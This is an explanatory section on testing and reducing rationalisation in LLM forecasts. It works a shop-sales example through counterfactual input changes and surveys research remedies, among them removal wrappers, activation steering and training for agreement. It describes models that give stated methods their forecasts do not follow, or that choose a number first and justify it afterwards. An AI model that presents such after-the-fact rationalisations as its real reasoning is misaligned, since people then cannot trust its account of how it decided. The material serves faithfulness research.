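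## Testing for rationalisation and reducing it

Anyone who can prompt a model can test whether its stated method predicts how its forecasts change. Reducing rationalisation is harder. Several methods have made forecasts more accurate or explanations more convincing, but researchers have rarely measured whether the explanations also became more faithful.

### A test that needs only ordinary access

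The test has five steps:

1. Run the same prompt several times, each in a new conversation, and record how much the forecasts vary.
2. Recompute every claim in the rationale that the data can confirm or refute.
3. Ask for the number alone, as an approximation to the forced answer.
4. Change an input that the rationale names, and work out what forecast the stated method now implies.
5. Run the altered prompt as often as the original one, and compare the observed shift with the implied shift.

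The test measures simulatability, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does, but when a rationale states a numerical rule, the tester can calculate the forecast it implies instead of asking a reader to predict it. Running the two versions in separate conversations keeps the model from comparing them. Gong and colleagues found that models often recognised how two scenarios should differ when they saw both together, but did much worse when they had to predict each one separately.

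Suppose the shop model again forecasts 110 for month nine, but its explanation is now the three-month average, 105.67, plus 4.33. Five runs give 110, 110, 111, 110 and 109, with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

The arithmetic is correct, since (103 + 109 + 105) / 3 = 105.67, and adding 4.33 gives 110. This is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because any forecast equals the three-month average plus some remainder. The 4.33 also has no obvious source in the sales history. Sales exceeded the average of the three preceding months by 5.67 in month five and 5.33 in month seven, and fell below it in months four, six and eight. A forced answer of 110 would not show whether the model arrived at the number or the rule first.

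Changing the input is more informative. If month eight falls from 105 to 95, the three-month average falls to (103 + 109 + 95) / 3 = 102.33, and the stated rule implies a forecast of 102.33 + 4.33 = 106.67. If the model still forecasts 110, then

implied shift = 110 − 106.67 = 3.33,

observed shift = 110 − 110 = 0.

The gap is too large for random variation to explain. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and each version has n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n). With s = 0.71 and n = 5, the standard error is 0.45, and the implied shift is more than seven times as large.

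The new explanation also matters. If the model now describes 110 as 102.33 plus 7.67, it has corrected the arithmetic by changing the remainder to keep the total at 110.

### What a pass or a fail proves

Failing the test shows that the stated rule does not describe the model's forecasts for both series. It does not show how the model reached 110, because several methods would give that figure.

| Possible method | Original series | Month eight lowered to 95 | Shift |
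|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average plus 4.33 | 110 | 106.67 | 3.33 |
| Six-month average plus 5 | 110 | 108.33 | 1.67 |
| Latest figure plus 5 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Recent high plus 1 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Always 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

A further change to the data can narrow down the explanations for the forecast. Changing month seven from 109 to 106 makes 107 the highest figure. A model that adds 1 to the recent high would then forecast 108, while a model with a fixed answer would still forecast 110.

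A fail also doesn't prove that the original explanation was false. Every earlier monthly fall was 4, but the altered series drops by 14 in its last month, so the model might have used the stated rule on the original series and treated 95 as an error in the altered one. Lowering month eight to 102 instead would avoid the kind of unnatural input that Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about, but the implied shift would be only 1.00, about twice the standard error with five runs per version. Twenty runs per version would reduce the standard error to 0.22 and make the shift much easier to detect.

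If the forecasts instead fall to about 107, the rationale passes. This shows that month eight influences the forecast by about the stated amount, but other rules could give that month the same weight. If the model uses a three-month average, changing month six or seven by the same amount should have the same effect, and changing month two should have none. A rationale that passes all these checks might still describe the model's behaviour without having helped to produce the forecast, because the checks change the data and not the reasoning. A rationale such as "momentum remains supportive" implies no particular shift, so it can't be tested this way.

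The change to month two serves as a control. *NVExplain* (2026) illustrates why one is needed. It tested explanations that rank past values by their importance to a numerical model's forecast, replacing the top-ranked values with the dataset average and measuring how far the forecast moved. Values chosen at random passed this test in 7–17% of cases, depending on the dataset. On exchange rates, random choices passed in 17.3% of cases, while a ranking based on attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network links different parts of its input, passed in 13.3%. Without the random comparison, that 13.3% might look like slight evidence for the ranking.

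Gong and colleagues' results on share prices suggest that models often fail to adjust when the history changes. If a model's answers to the two versions of a case were independent, the chance of getting both right would be

accuracy on the original version × accuracy on the altered version.

All ten models got both answers in a pair right less often than expected, by 6.3 to 16.4 percentage points. Qwen-Plus, for example, did so in 4.3% of pairs, compared with an expected 20.7%. Repeating the same answer would produce this pattern, because the correct answers in each pair differ. For traffic histories, however, the difference was close to zero.

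### Leaving the number to another program

One remedy is to stop the language model from producing the number. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* describes LAFP, a system in which a time-series foundation model generates every value and a language model chooses among its proposals.

LAFP divides the forecast period into windows, and the foundation model proposes eight continuations for each. A language model called the Ranker reads them together with any accompanying text, such as a heatwave warning, and decides whether the text is relevant to that window. If so, it ranks the proposals, and the proposal in position i receives a starting weight of

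e^(−i) / Σ e^(−j),

summed over all eight positions j. The top proposal gets about 63% of the weight and the next about 23%. The foundation model then completes the forecast, and a language model called the Judge scores how well it fits the text, from 0 to 9. The system repeats this process 64 times, increasingly exploring the options that have scored well.

The researchers tested LAFP on two benchmarks, pairing two foundation models with four small language models. In all 16 combinations, LAFP was at least as accurate as the foundation model alone. It reduced the error by up to about 6% on one benchmark and 60% on the other. But on the benchmark with the smaller gains, a language model that reasoned step by step and wrote the numbers itself had the lowest error, at 0.220 compared with 0.245 for the best version of LAFP. Adding irrelevant sentences raised LAFP's error by about 2%, compared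 with 20–29% for language models that forecast directly.

The study measured these gains in accuracy but did not test explanations. Its design still limits what a truthful explanation could claim. Suppose the foundation model proposes 107, 109 and 112 for the shop, and the language model chooses 112 because the shop has advertised a sale. Citing the sale as the reason for choosing 112 could be faithful, but citing crossing averages would not explain where 112 came from. The Judge's approval is also not a reliable sign of accuracy, because its scores had almost no relation to the forecast error with one of the two foundation models.

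Code offers another way to separate the calculation from the model's description of it. Xu and colleagues note that agents can write executable forecasting programs instead of stating numbers. If the published number comes from running such a program, anyone can test it by lowering month eight to 95 and running it again. The program accurately shows how the number was calculated, but not necessarily why the model chose that calculation. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, point out that hidden influences can still affect which program a model writes. A model that already favours 110 could write a program that adds 4.33 to the three-month average. The program would pass the test even though the model had picked 4.33 to reach its preferred number.

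An agent may also run code and then ignore the result. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) therefore uses a judge that reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agent based its answer mainly on code output, on "eyeballing" the data or on the format of the question.

### Supplying evidence for the explanation

Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, have a language model explain a finished forecast, so the explanation is post hoc by design. Their main example is the NASDAQ-100 share index. Their system collects the factors that analysts cited in past reports, such as unemployment, and finds current data or news about each. It splits each numerical series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, describes these in words, and gives the descriptions to the model that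 writes the explanation.

Another language model checks the explanation against a list of economic principles, one of which is that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot cause the index to rise. A judge model also compares the explanation with an analyst's. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. A negative persuasiveness score means the judge preferred the analysts' explanations more often.

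| Added to the prompt | Contradiction rate | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | −0.72 |
| Descriptions of the series | 0.065 | −0.54 |
| News summaries | 0.086 | −0.60 |
| Example explanations | 0.090 | −0.67 |
| All three | 0.066 | −0.54 |

Describing the series in words cut contradictions by a quarter, while news summaries alone barely affected them. The stronger model o3 did better. The judge rated its explanations as good as or better than the analysts' in every comparison, but this sample had only five explanations.

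The system improves plausibility but could not improve accuracy, because the forecast was already fixed and the system has no information about how the forecasting method reached it. The consistency check could even penalise a faithful explanation. If a forecasting program had raised its forecast because interest rates rose, saying so would contradict the stated principle, and the system could send the explanation back for rewriting.

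Evidence available before the forecast can at least influence the number, but it doesn't always improve it. For example, adding event counts made the conflict forecasts worse.

### Making the forecast depend on the analysis

Koa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis*, tried to connect technical commentary to the forecast itself. Their system, Verbal Technical Analysis, forecasts share prices for the next ten trading days. A language model receives past prices and indicators such as moving averages and momentum, reasons about them in words, and writes its own forecast. During training, it earns a reward of

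r = 1 / (λ × ‖ŷ − y‖²),

where ŷ is its forecast, y is the actual prices, λ is a scaling constant and ‖ŷ − y‖² is the sum of the squared errors. With λ = 1, a squared error of 4 earns 0.25 and a squared error of 1 earns 1. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, Koa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the reasoning traces that had led to its most accurate forecasts. Apart from a reward for using the required format, nothing in the training scores the reasoning itself.

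The final forecast comes from a separate network. This network makes one forecast from past prices alone and another that also takes account of the maximum, minimum and mean of the language model's forecast. It combines them as

final forecast = price-only forecast + s × (adjusted forecast − price-only forecast),

with s set to 0.1. If the price-only forecast is 107 and the adjusted forecast is 110, the result is 107 + 0.1 × 3 = 107.3. If a gloomier analysis had lowered the adjusted forecast to 104, the result would be 106.7. The system therefore does make the forecast depend on the analysis, but only weakly. The words themselves never reach the final network, so two opposite arguments that led to the same three numbers would produce the same forecast.

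Accuracy improved, with a mean squared error of 0.1178 across four collections of shares, compared with 0.1235 for the best competing method. Most of the language model's improvement came from training, which cut its error on one collection from 0.0949 to 0.0686. Combining the model with the other network reduced the error further, to 0.0659.

Plausibility improved too. In a blind comparison, 25 finance professionals rated the system's output above that of GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1 on all five criteria. Its average score for depth was 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for DeepSeek-R1.

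Koa and colleagues did not test faithfulness. In their sample trace, the model lists a recent upward trend, weak buying pressure and signs that the share is overbought, then writes "I'll assume a slight correction followed by a rebound". The indicators point in different directions, so they would have suited many other forecasts equally well. An experimenter could test the trace by reversing one indicator and checking whether the language model's own forecast changes, using the forecast as it stands before the second network dilutes the effect.

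### Training and scoring for agreement

In TimeOmni-o1, the November 2026 system, a foundation model makes forecasts from a language model's reasoning. Its training links the reasoning to the forecast more closely. Zhang and colleagues also used forecast errors to adjust the language model, so it was trained to write text that helps the forecast. The average forecast error was about 6% lower with reasoning than in a version trained without it.

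The evidence for faithfulness is partial. The researchers showed that stronger wording raised the forecast, but they did this by editing instructions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, not by TimeOmni-o1. The result therefore does not show that TimeOmni-o1's reasoning leads to the instruction it writes.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how well the text supported the forecast, from 1 to 5. The system's own text averaged 3.26, modestly higher than the 2.53 for text from a randomly chosen other case. On questions about a series, where the answer is text, the corresponding scores were 4.72 and 1.45.

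Rewarding a model for reasoning that agrees with its forecast could teach it to write better rationalisations, because reasoning written to fit the forecast afterwards can also score well for agreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that high scores leave this possibility open. They argue that a rationalisation would support wrong answers as strongly as correct ones, whereas TimeOmni-o1's support scores on questions about time series averaged 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.90 for correct ones. But wrong answers are often harder to defend, so a model that rationalised every answer might show the same difference.

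Training on good explanations does not solve the problem either. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on ordinary cases that included the correct answer, the relevant evidence and a short rationale. The models became better at selecting evidence, but not consistently better at using it to answer pairs of cases that required different answers.

Luo and colleagues mention training methods more closely tied to faithfulness, including one by Hase and Potts that trains a model to write reasoning from which a reader can predict its answers to altered questions. A version for forecasting could alter a question and reward the rationale if the model's forecast shifts as the rationale implies. A rationale that only fitted the original forecast would then receive little reward, unless the model also learned to follow the rule it had stated.

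### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues take a different approach with a method they call the removal wrapper. It does not try to make the explanation mention every influence. It removes the influences that the explanation leaves out:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An auxiliary language model lists the pieces of information in the question and deletes those that the explanation does not credit.
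3. The original model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this second answer and its explanation.

The method needs no access to the model's weights. Luo and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly each piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanations cited it as an influence. They first used factual questions, selected because a hint had changed the model's answer, and then questions designed to reveal social stereotypes.

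| Correlation (1 is a perfect match) | Original model | With the removal wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.873 |
| Hints, Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.924 |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| Stereotypes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 |

The gains were large on the questions with hints, where the method had most to remove, but smaller on the stereotype questions, where the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The study is still the most direct evidence that any of these remedies improves faithfulness, although none of its questions involved a forecast and it did not report accuracy.

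The method could help with knowledge leakage. In the November 2008 example from *Fake Date Tests*, the explanation left out the date, so the wrapper would delete it and query the model again. The model could then use its memory of the financial crisis only if it recognised the period from the figures.

In the shop example, a rationale based on the three-month average relies only on months six to eight, so the wrapper would delete the other five. The model would no longer have most of the alternating pattern, and its forecast might get worse even as its explanation became more complete.

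Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper also cannot correct an explanation that credits something the model did not use. If the model picks 110 because it is a round number but cites the three-month average, the wrapper keeps those three months, and the model can pick 110 again for the same reason. To address such cases, they combined the wrapper with a method that splits the question into parts and has the model answer each separately. On the stereotype questions, this cut the number of credited but unused factors for Qwen3.5-27B from 25 to 12.

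### Steering internal features

Developers with access to a model's internals can try to change what it relies on by altering its activations, which is called steering. In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Humzah Merchant and Bradford Levy used this technique to reduce knowledge leakage. They relied on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. To steer the model, they set one feature to a chosen value and converted the result back into activations:

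steered activations = W × (z + (ν − z_j) × e_j) + b.

Here z is the list of feature values, z_j is the current value of the chosen feature, ν is its new value, and e_j is a list with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. W and b are the parts of the autoencoder that turn features back into activations.

Merchant and Levy found candidate features by asking models about past events that prediction markets had covered. If a model chose the outcome the market had favoured, they classed the answer as date-aware. If it chose the actual outcome when the market had favoured another, they classed the answer as influenced by later knowledge. They then looked for features that were more active in one group than in the other.

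Of five candidate features in Gemma 3 27B, only one proved useful, a time-awareness feature labelled "by and before". In the tests, the model had to predict which firms a company would try to buy, or what would drive a drug company's growth. Amplifying the feature substantially reduced the model's use of later knowledge. Suppressing the features associated with later knowledge had no such effect.

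Steering also did not reliably change the answers to the prediction-market questions used to identify the features. Merchant and Levy suspect that the model had not learned what people expected at the time, so steering it away from the real outcome did not make it choose the market's favourite. In Qwen 3.5 27B, one feature seemed to reduce leakage partly by making the model misidentify the period the question was about.

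The study measured leakage and general ability, not the accuracy of real forecasts or the faithfulness of explanations. The prompt about drug companies may also have encouraged guessing, because it included an instruction not to answer "I don't know".

### Allowing the model to abstain

A model that has only a default forecast could abstain instead. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) studies abstention in numerical models that forecast several future steps at once. It compares three versions, which give the model increasing flexibility in which part of the period it forecasts. More flexibility led to lower errors on the forecasts the model did make. The improvement comes from forecasting selectively, and the study did not involve written explanations.

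Training can teach a language model to abstain, or a separate rule can withhold answers when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. A trained model may therefore seem better at identifying questions it would answer wrongly than it is.

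A threshold requires a good measure of confidence. Agreement between runs is not enough, because a model can repeat a habitual round number as consistently as a carefully calculated one.

Abstaining from the forecast also doesn't help a user who needs a number. The model could instead label 110 as a guess slightly above the recent high, and the same test can check that explanation. Lowering month eight to 95 leaves the recent high at 109, so the explanation implies no change in the forecast, and a model that still forecast 110 would pass.
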